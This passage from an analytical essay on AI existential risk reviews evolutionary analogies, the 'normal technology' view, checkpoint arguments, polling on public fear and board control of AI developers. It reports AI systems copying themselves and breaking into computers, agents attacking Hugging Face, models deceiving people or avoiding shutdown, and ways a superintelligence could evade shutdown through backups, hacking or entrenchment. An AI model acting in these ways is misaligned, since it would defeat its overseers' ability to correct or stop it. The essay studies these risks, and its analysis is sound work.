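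A harder problem for Boudry is that people breed AI for the trait that might let it escape their control. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait made them harder to manage. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control animals largely because humans are more intelligent. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, adds that humans have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. Boudry answers that greater ability does not bring a desire to dominate. This is plausible, but it does not show that people could correct a very capable system whose goals had turned out wrong for some other reason.

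Many different people also control how AI is bred. Anyone can alter an open-weight model, and a developer may select for obedience while a criminal selects for skill at getting past security filters. Boudry compares this to the thousands of people who bred crops and dogs in medieval times, each with their own preferences. He argues that this variety makes it less likely that all AI will become one power-hungry type. This seems right, but a single dangerous type could still do serious harm.

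Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism in the same journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry concedes the point about outward behaviour but says the same was true of animal breeders for thousands of years. This defence is weak because a breeder's mistake affected one litter, while a developer may run the same model a billion times. A fault that appears once in a million uses would probably not show up in ten thousand tests, but would appear about a thousand times in a billion uses.

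Hendrycks also argues that a system that understood how people were selecting it could hide its selfishness to survive. Boudry and Friederich object that such a system would have to be selfish already, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness evolved. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but they acknowledge that it does not rule out AI becoming deceptive in some other way, such as through training.

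#### If AI went feral

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They think this behaviour could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though they do not attribute the behaviour itself to evolution. Trying to delete self-copying AI might then make matters worse, because an imperfect attempt would leave behind the systems that were best at evading deletion, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

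Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which people would use obedient AI to hunt down feral AI. He points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and that computer viruses have never caused a true catastrophe. But no virus so far has been able to plan, and Boudry acknowledges that humans are the exception to his rule about extinction, because their far greater intelligence allowed them to hunt several large animals to extinction. He replies that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people, so he is relying on the domesticated systems to be capable enough and to stay obedient.

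Both sides would restrict self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues want regulators to act now, citing the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry dislikes the principle because it tends to ignore what people lose by doing without a technology, but still endorses a ban on releasing such agents. A ban would have to define clearly what it covers. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators first need a repeatable way to measure whether a system's capacity to evolve is great enough to require controls.

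Unlike with a wild species, there is little reason to expect AI to evolve an animal's selfishness as long as people control how it is copied. That protection would end if people lost control, and even with it, AI might acquire harmful goals during training.

### Mutual dependence

Species often need each other. Richards and colleagues argue that popular accounts of evolution exaggerate competition, and that natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between species. AI depends on people for electricity, chips, data centres and repairs. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity, they write, because it would need people as much as we need oxygen-producing plants.

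Butler offered the same reassurance in 1863. It holds only as long as machines need people, as Richards and colleagues recognise. They say AI might decide to get rid of people if machines ran the whole economy, from mining and shipping to building power plants. In 2023 they considered such automation unlikely for the foreseeable future, mainly because robotics was progressing much more slowly than software.

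AI could also need people and still rule them. A relationship can help two species multiply even when one of them makes all the decisions. Cattle are among the most numerous large mammals on Earth because humans find them useful, but humans decide when they breed and die.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey argues that people and their AI devices could begin to evolve as a unit if parents passed the devices' algorithms on to their children. A family's success would then depend partly on the software it inherited. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg suggest that natural selection might eventually act on the combination of human and AI, as it acts on an animal rather than on each of its cells.

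People could lose control even without a conflict between species. "Many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy", according to an announcement of the work from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. The bacteria that became part of larger cells more than a billion years ago flourished there but can no longer live independently. The announcement adds that any merger between humans and AI will depend more on societies and institutions than on technology. The biology of mutualism therefore makes extinction look less likely, at least while machines need people, but it doesn't guarantee that people would remain in charge.

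AI's indifference to people would not be very reassuring either. Elephants and moths can ignore each other because they want different things and neither changes the world much, but people harm gorillas without any grudge against them.

### Many AI systems with different goals

Different companies build AI systems for customers who may be competitors or enemies, so the systems may not be on the same side, though the word "species" suggests they would be. Boudry also doubts that even one system has unified goals like an animal's, because evolved creatures have lasting drives and a deep impulse to preserve themselves, while the goals of AI are narrow and depend on the context. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for brief tasks and have no lasting identity.

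Séb Krier of Google had already made this criticism of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI. The group replied that its scenario contained many AI systems with different goals, and that people in frontier laboratories talk about AI motivations because it helps them predict behaviour. Boudry thinks this reply misses the point, since Krier was asking whether any one system has a coherent set of goals. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that both sides are partly right, because the agents' goal was narrow, as Boudry would expect, but hundreds of them pursued it together.

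Divisions among AI systems would not necessarily protect people. Humans displaced gorillas without uniting against them. Farmers, loggers and hunters pursued separate interests and often competed for the same land, which gave each a reason to clear it before someone else did. Competing AI systems could displace people in the same way.

Still, divisions among AI systems would give people opportunities that gorillas never had. People can use one system to monitor another, or refuse to rely on a single developer. Monitoring works best when the systems differ, because two copies of the same model may share a flaw that the monitor would then miss. The objection refutes the picture of AI as a unified invading species, but people could lose control without such an invasion.

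### Intelligence and power

A brilliant person with no money, office or supporters has little power, and the same could be true of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but remained under human control. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable.

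Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that humans owe their power to tools more than to their brains. A system could be extremely capable and still have only the access people gave it. They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. The control methods in *AI as Normal Technology* include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system no more access than its task requires.

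They also expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people have to change how they work before the products have much effect. The slow pace would give institutions time to adapt.

One difficulty is that AI can use tools too. A chimpanzee cannot write a program or pay someone to run an errand, but an AI agent with an internet connection and some money can. People can also use AI as a tool, so the contest is between AI acting alone and people assisted by AI. People have a good chance if their AI does what they want, which is again the problem of alignment. Organisations must also be willing to withhold access, even when a competitor gains an advantage by granting it, and able to enforce the limits they set, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.

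#### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They take AI's potential to transform society seriously and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They want to know which of those delays protect patients and which reformers could safely shorten.

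The three researchers criticise both people who think superintelligence will overcome all such obstacles and people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged. They place many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics in the first group. They recommend alignment among other defences, and they think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

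The 2025 essay argued that keeping control of AI did not require "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs", while the 2026 article says that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". These statements are compatible, since the essay mainly opposed attempts to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. But the later article makes it clearer that AI will remain normal only if society does a great deal of work.

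Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, the process that Good called an intelligence explosion. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks where success is easy to check and its abilities on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The gap could explain why AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, where others can check a proof, but still struggles to decide which research is worth doing. The gap may not last, and Narayanan has said that AI could overcome these limitations soon.

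Narayanan has also said where his own argument might fail. He expects that people will still be needed for the poorly defined work between tasks, even if AI can do every task that someone can clearly specify. He considers this human bottleneck essential for keeping control. He says the balance "can break" if AI improves itself in a closed loop without people, and he suggests that regulators focus on such loops. This is a large concession, because people who fear superintelligence are worried about exactly this kind of loop.

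The joint statement *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) had already set out some points on which Kapoor and other supporters of the "normal technology" view agree with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. It says that AI will behave mostly like a normal tool until strong artificial general intelligence appears, if it ever does. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what happens after that point. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams writes that each main claim about superintelligence combines a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt the speed, but slow change would not by itself guarantee that people kept control in the end.

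Their objection does show that control doesn't follow from intelligence alone. Anyone who predicts that AI will take over has to explain how it would gain power, much of which people would have to give it or fail to protect.

### Checkpoints before a catastrophe

If AI has to acquire power in stages, people may be able to stop it at one of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument briefly when he imagined an all-powerful, malevolent computer and advised, "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice AI wiping them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, although he was mainly worried about people misusing it.

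*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns such remarks into a formal argument. The first premise is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. The second premise is that people can intervene at every checkpoint they reach. The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making appropriate decisions.

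Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, and hack into military systems. It could make backup copies before anyone tried to shut it down. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banking that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

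Some of this reasoning is too quick. Knowing that a system is superintelligent doesn't tell us whether a weapon is connected to a network or whether a backup would go undetected. A very capable system might still lack equipment it needs or be unable to act quickly enough. But Schmidt's confidence is no better founded, because people often find it hard to turn off systems they depend on, even when the systems don't resist.

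Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is more promising. Relying on it would work only if people could recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Recognising one is difficult because new models sometimes have abilities their developers did not predict, and tools for explaining how a model works can produce plausible but misleading explanations. Leading experts also disagree so deeply about the risk that at least one group must be fundamentally wrong.

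Agreement may be even harder to reach. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, and no frontier laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that companies that would not stop when profits were still limited are unlikely to act responsibly when more is at stake. One of them, Uuk, works for the institute, so he is not a neutral judge. One rejected request is also weak evidence of what companies would do under a law or after a disaster.

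Another weakness of the checkpoints argument is that, even if all its premises are true, it shows only that people could prevent a catastrophe, not that they will. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that people could. The argument is a good answer to fatalism, and it helps identify the decisions that matter, such as whether to automate weapons or chip production. But it is not a reason to be unconcerned about how people will make those decisions.

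### The conclusion that the comparison can support

The comparison with other species cannot show that AI will want power, that it will act as a single group, or that people will be unable to stop it. It also cannot be used to estimate the probability of losing control of AI, because humans are the only clear example of a species that came to dominate the others through its intelligence. The claim that loss of control is likely needs separate evidence about how training shapes AI's goals, how well people can detect problems, and how much power people will hand over to AI.

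People have been able to decide their own future partly because no other beings on Earth could plan and cooperate as well. The comparison can support the more modest conclusion that, if AI takes away that advantage, people will need another way to stay in control. Gorillas had no other way, but people still choose which AI systems to build and what to let them do.

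## How many people are afraid, and how well informed is the fear?

Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and about a quarter of voters think AI will probably drive humanity extinct. Yet only 6% of voters count AI among their two most important issues. These figures are compatible because people can worry about an outcome they don't expect, and even those who expect it may not make it a priority. Researchers use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people when they vote or rank priorities, as distinct from what they think about it.

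### Four questions about human survival

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September. Two weeks earlier, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Jain (2026), the magazine's director of political data, discusses the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) includes a YouGov poll from March 2025.

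| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First, September 2026, in The Express Tribune | How great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 37% significant or almost certain |
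| YouGov, March 2025, cited by Future of Life Institute | Whether they were concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | Whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. "Could potentially" asks only about a possibility, and people can be concerned about a danger they think improbable, as most people who insure a house against fire are. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the total to mean that 73% believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, which is fair only if a very small chance counts as a risk.

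Public First asked how large the risk was, and 26% of respondents chose "moderate", an answer that people who have never thought about the matter could also give. The Argument asked voters whether extinction was likely, and many fewer said it was.

Quinnipiac and YouGov worded their questions differently, and Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers while YouGov questions people online, so the table does not show that fear doubled between March 2025 and September 2026. Fear may well have grown, but only polls that asked the same question in the same way could show by how much.

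The most extreme answers need particular caution, because people who answer carelessly or as a joke can inflate the figure for any rare opinion. Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. So the 17% who told Public First that AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity may include some who do not believe it.

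### General attitudes to AI

Pollsters more often ask whether AI is good or bad overall, and the answers they offer can affect the results as much as the question does. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer, "equally excited and concerned."

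Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. The negative share is almost the same as Pew's, but the positive share is nearly four times Pew's 9%. The questions differ, but the comparison suggests that many people who take the middle position lean towards optimism when they have to choose. Citing only the 9% would therefore make Americans seem more pessimistic than they are.

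People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on their own lives. *Americans and AI 2026*, an earlier Pew study (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), asked 5,119 adults in February about AI's impact over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one. For their own lives, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one.

The most stable result is that most people think AI is advancing too quickly. In Pew's February survey, 63% said so. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% gave a similar answer when the Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Pew also let people say that they were not sure, and 16% did. That option seems to have attracted people who would otherwise have called the pace about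 right or too slow, since the share who said "too fast" was almost the same in both surveys.

People are more hopeful when asked about science. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45.4% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% thought it would make life worse. But 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes. Many people evidently expect both benefits and harm, which is reasonable, because a technology can cure diseases and still do serious damage.

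### People or machines as the danger

These polls pick up other fears besides the fear of superior machines. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. That 33% is far smaller than the 73% who are concerned about survival, some of whom may be thinking of a person who uses AI to make a weapon.

A forced-choice question doesn't measure how many people fear both autonomous AI and criminals. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is consistent with the Quinnipiac result, because someone who worries about autonomous AI can worry even more about criminals.

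More ordinary concerns are just as widespread. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who put the loss of jobs first, including his own, and also mentioned the robots in *Terminator*.

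People who endorse "human control" could also mean several things by it, such as preventing a takeover or giving a person the last word on a mortgage. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each decision, about half (45% to 54%) would not let AI play any part. Much of the public demand for control is about who makes everyday decisions, and people can want that control without having any view on superintelligence.

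In Public First's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The partisan gap is wider on how serious AI's risks are in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans consider them very serious.

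### Few people make AI a priority

Jain's figures show that the fear of extinction carries little weight in politics. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so, about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, put AI in their top two. Among all voters the share was 6%, or about one in seventeen, so expecting extinction made almost no difference to how people ranked AI.

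"Don't care", the phrase in Jain's title, is only one possible reason voters leave AI off their list of top issues. Some may have formed their opinion about extinction when the pollster asked, and forgotten it by the next question. Others may think the danger is fifty years away and worry more about paying this month's rent. Some may see no politician who seems able to do anything about AI. The poll also let voters name only two issues, so a concern that ranked third for everyone would score zero.

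Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their lives, after which opinion can move fast. He compares it with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular, but they did not show how much this would hurt Republicans until the ruling was overturned in 2022. He also has some evidence from AI itself, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worried that only a crisis would make the issue salient.

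Between Quinnipiac's polls of March and September 2026, AI agents attacked a company and the heads of frontier developers called for a slowdown. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. A distant company's security breach apparently did not change what people expected from AI at home or at work. It may have changed how they ranked AI among other issues, which Quinnipiac's question did not measure. By October, disputes over data centres had become prominent in several election campaigns.

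### Other countries

Americans are wary of AI by international standards. In Ipsos polls cited in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

Ipsos collected those answers in 2024 and asked about products people could already buy, so they are weak evidence about fear of superintelligence. Online samples in poorer countries also tend to overrepresent better-educated city dwellers. But the differences between countries are too large to dismiss for these reasons. Since the technology is much the same everywhere, they suggest that what people expect of AI depends partly on what recent technology and economic growth have done for them.

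### AI researchers

AI researchers usually answer in probabilities, so their views are hard to compare with public opinion. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them, and 1,321 answered a question about the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

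The median is compatible with Quinnipiac's 73%. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully have told Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. The Argument's poll shows a real difference, because the voters who called extinction likely presumably meant a chance well above 5%.

Critics have questioned whether the researchers who answered were typical. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. If others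 declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate the profession's fear.

The survey's organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they know small changes in framing affect the answers, so they ask the question in several ways and report the differences. About one in seven of those invited took part. The organisers also looked up demographic details of many people who had not responded, to check how representative the sample was. This check is sensible, but it cannot answer Dietterich's objection, because two researchers of the same age and nationality may have opposite views on extinction.

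Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, organisers asked the audience nearly the same question. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. Self-selection may explain much of the difference, since people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, but AI had also advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

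The newest large survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered a much wider range of harms. In late 2025, 272 experts from several countries took part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. They judged that, if people carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks they considered each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

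"Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, so these estimates cannot be compared with the 5% for extinction. Even when the experts assumed people would take practical precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Like the public, they emphasised dangers from how people use AI. They judged AI's users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments.

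### Is the fear a product of ignorance?

People who knew more about AI were more afraid of it in a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, which is evidence against the idea that people fear AI because they don't understand it. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October and tested what they knew about AI's current abilities. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) divides them into high-scoring (24%), moderate (61%) and low-scoring (15%) groups. The questions used the term "superhuman AI", with a definition that matches superintelligence.

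| View of superintelligence | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| The chance that it becomes impossible to control is a good reason not to develop it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Nobody should develop it, or only once it is proven safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Someone will develop it | 77% | 66% | 54% |

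However, the test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. Fewer than half of the respondents got the first right, and even fewer got the second. People who had read alarming news about AI would therefore score higher, and so would frightened people who guessed that AI could do alarming things. Fear may have raised some scores, which would explain part of the pattern in the table.

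The pattern reverses when people rate their own knowledge. Among those who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 46% supported developing AI without restrictions, as did 52% of people who worked in AI. Opponents of superintelligence were more likely than average to say they had little or no knowledge of AI, and 27% of them had never used an AI tool. Whether the fearful seem well informed therefore depends on whether pollsters test their knowledge or ask them to rate it. People who work in AI presumably know more about it than most, but they also earn a living from it, which may partly explain their support.

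The Rutgers researchers found good reason to distrust people's ratings of their own AI knowledge. In July 2026 they asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce if everyone had to choose an answer. People who used AI every day were more confident, with 82% saying they understood the basics, but they averaged only 49%.

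Half of all adults described themselves as worried about AI, and so did 48% of daily users. The survey used a non-random online sample, so its exact figures are less reliable than Pew's. But Pew's results also count against the idea that unfamiliarity causes the fear. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

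Political loyalty may affect opinion about AI more than facts do. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers team that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, though overall confidence had hardly changed. The change of president is a more likely reason than a discovery about AI, since it is hard to think of one that would have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats.

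Most people know little about AI, but ignorance alone does not explain their fear. Their ignorance also does not show that the fear is mistaken, because the people who know most about AI disagree about whether it will escape human control.

### Do AI companies and the media create the fear?

Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, and therefore useful to businesses. Such talk might also draw attention away from harms the companies already cause, and lead to regulation that only large firms can afford.

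In Public First's poll of Americans, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But in a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even if a chief executive believes a warning, the company can still profit from it.

Public fear of AI is older than the AI companies' warnings. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) lists a poll from the mid-2010s in which 44% of Americans were worried about AI as a threat to human existence and 55% were not. Anthropic did not exist at the time, and OpenAI had barely begun work, if it existed at all.

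Attitudes have not closely followed the warnings since then. In May 2023 the heads of three frontier developers signed the statement on extinction. According to Gallup (2026), Americans' attitudes to AI then improved for two years before worsening in 2026, especially among young adults. Gallup asked about AI in general, so fear of extinction could have grown even as people came to like chatbots. But a campaign to frighten the public should have had some visible effect on attitudes in those two years.

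The idea that fear is good advertising for AI looks weak, because the warnings have come with public demands for restrictions that companies selling AI would not want. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When it offered four options for what American companies should do, 47% preferred to slow down, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. These results don't rule out the suspicion that large firms want rules that burden their rivals.

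Experiments can separate the effect of a message from that of other events. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe, so the media can increase the fear. But the headlines did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried participants more than extinction did throughout.

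This is strong evidence against the claim that talk of extinction crowds out people's other worries. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where attention is scarcer. If a parliamentary committee spends an afternoon on superintelligence, it can't use that time to discuss biased hiring software.

Warnings from authorities may be less persuasive than the people who issue or criticize them think. Engagious (2026), a consultancy, tested arguments for AI safety rules on members of the public. In the first round, it cited other people's warnings as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks, and concluded that it had failed to make a plausible case. The same participants supported all six proposed policies, such as a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

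In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their everyday lives, yet 70% wanted the government to regulate AI much as it regulates food and medicines. People apparently regard safety rules for a powerful product as normal, and can want them without fearing extinction.

### Who people want to decide

The Future of Life Institute's survey also asked who should decide whether and how advanced AI is developed. For both superintelligence and AI that matches human experts, the most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. They came first only among people with low knowledge scores.

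The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and it gave respondents a description of superintelligence before they answered. They read that it could do things such as outmanoeuvre human organisations, that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits. A description was probably necessary, because few people have a settled view of superintelligence, but the answers show what people think after a short briefing from one side of the debate.

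Another weakness of the results on regulation is that respondents rated each approach separately and could approve of several. The institute emphasised that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and that 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. But regulation like that of ordinary software, which companies can usually release without anyone's permission, was also among the three most popular approaches, so many people must have endorsed conflicting policies. The figures are good evidence that Americans want some control over AI, but not that they prefer any particular form of it.

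Other pollsters have gotten different answers by offering different choices. Support for companies is evidently much higher when the alternative is politicians than when it is scientists. When Fox News asked voters whether Congress or the technology industry should steer AI's development, opinion was generally divided. Men and voters aged 65 and over preferred Congress, while women and younger voters preferred the industry.

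Many Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so effectively. In March 2026, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). But in Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI. This distrust helps explain the appeal of scientific bodies, although they cannot stop a company unless a government gives them the power to do so.

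### Fear without influence

Many people expect superintelligence to be developed even though they do not want it. In the institute's survey, 64% thought that nobody should develop it at all, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. But 67% expected someone to develop it, and 23% expected something to prevent it, so at least 31% of respondents both objected to development and expected it. Some of them may have expected developers to prove it safe first, which would satisfy their objection, but the most commonly expected outcome was development with minimal safeguards.

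Theusch, the truck driver, expressed this mood when he said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who feel threatened try to reduce the danger if they believe they can, but if they feel powerless, they try to reduce their fear instead by avoiding the subject or denying the problem. Most of the research behind this theory concerns health, where a frightened smoker can stop smoking, but no individual has a comparable remedy for superintelligence.

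Some of the institute's results look like withdrawal. Opponents of advanced AI were more likely than other people to seek no information about it. Among respondents who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with about 20% of all respondents. If Witte's theory applies, more warnings could make such people turn away unless they include something people can do.

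Other results suggest that expecting superintelligence does not make people give up. The respondents who knew most about AI's abilities were the most likely both to expect superintelligence and to want it stopped or delayed. In the Rutgers team's surveys, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026, and anger is more likely than worry to move people to act. But people can tell a pollster that they are angry or would support a pause without doing anything about it.

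The voters who expect extinction but still rank other issues higher could be resigned, unconvinced by their own answer, or waiting for a politician who offers a remedy. Pollsters could distinguish these groups by asking the same people how likely they think a disaster is, whether they think they can influence it, and what they have done about it. Resigned voters would become more active if they gained some real influence, while voters who never believed in the danger would not.

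## Who decides today how AI develops?

The executives of a few companies decide which frontier models to train, and usually when to release them. Founders, trustees or a nonprofit choose most of the directors who can dismiss those executives, and ordinary shareholders have little say. But the companies depend on suppliers and governments. In June 2026, the United States government forced Anthropic to withdraw models from the public. Most of these decisions are made in private, and outsiders learn of them from stock-market filings, company announcements and leaks.

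### What to train

The chief executive and a few senior researchers at an AI company choose how large a model to train, on what data and for which abilities, and the board approves the money. No American federal agency has to approve the training run. The company doesn't have to announce the run when it starts, so the public may not hear of a model until it is finished.

Whoever can replace the executives has the final say over these choices inside a company.

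| Developer | Who chooses most of the board | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, if it breaks its agreements with them |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The co-founders and employees, acting together |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who held just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, in 2025 | Other shareholders, if Page and Brin disagree |
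| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who held about 61% of the votes in 2025 | No other shareholder |
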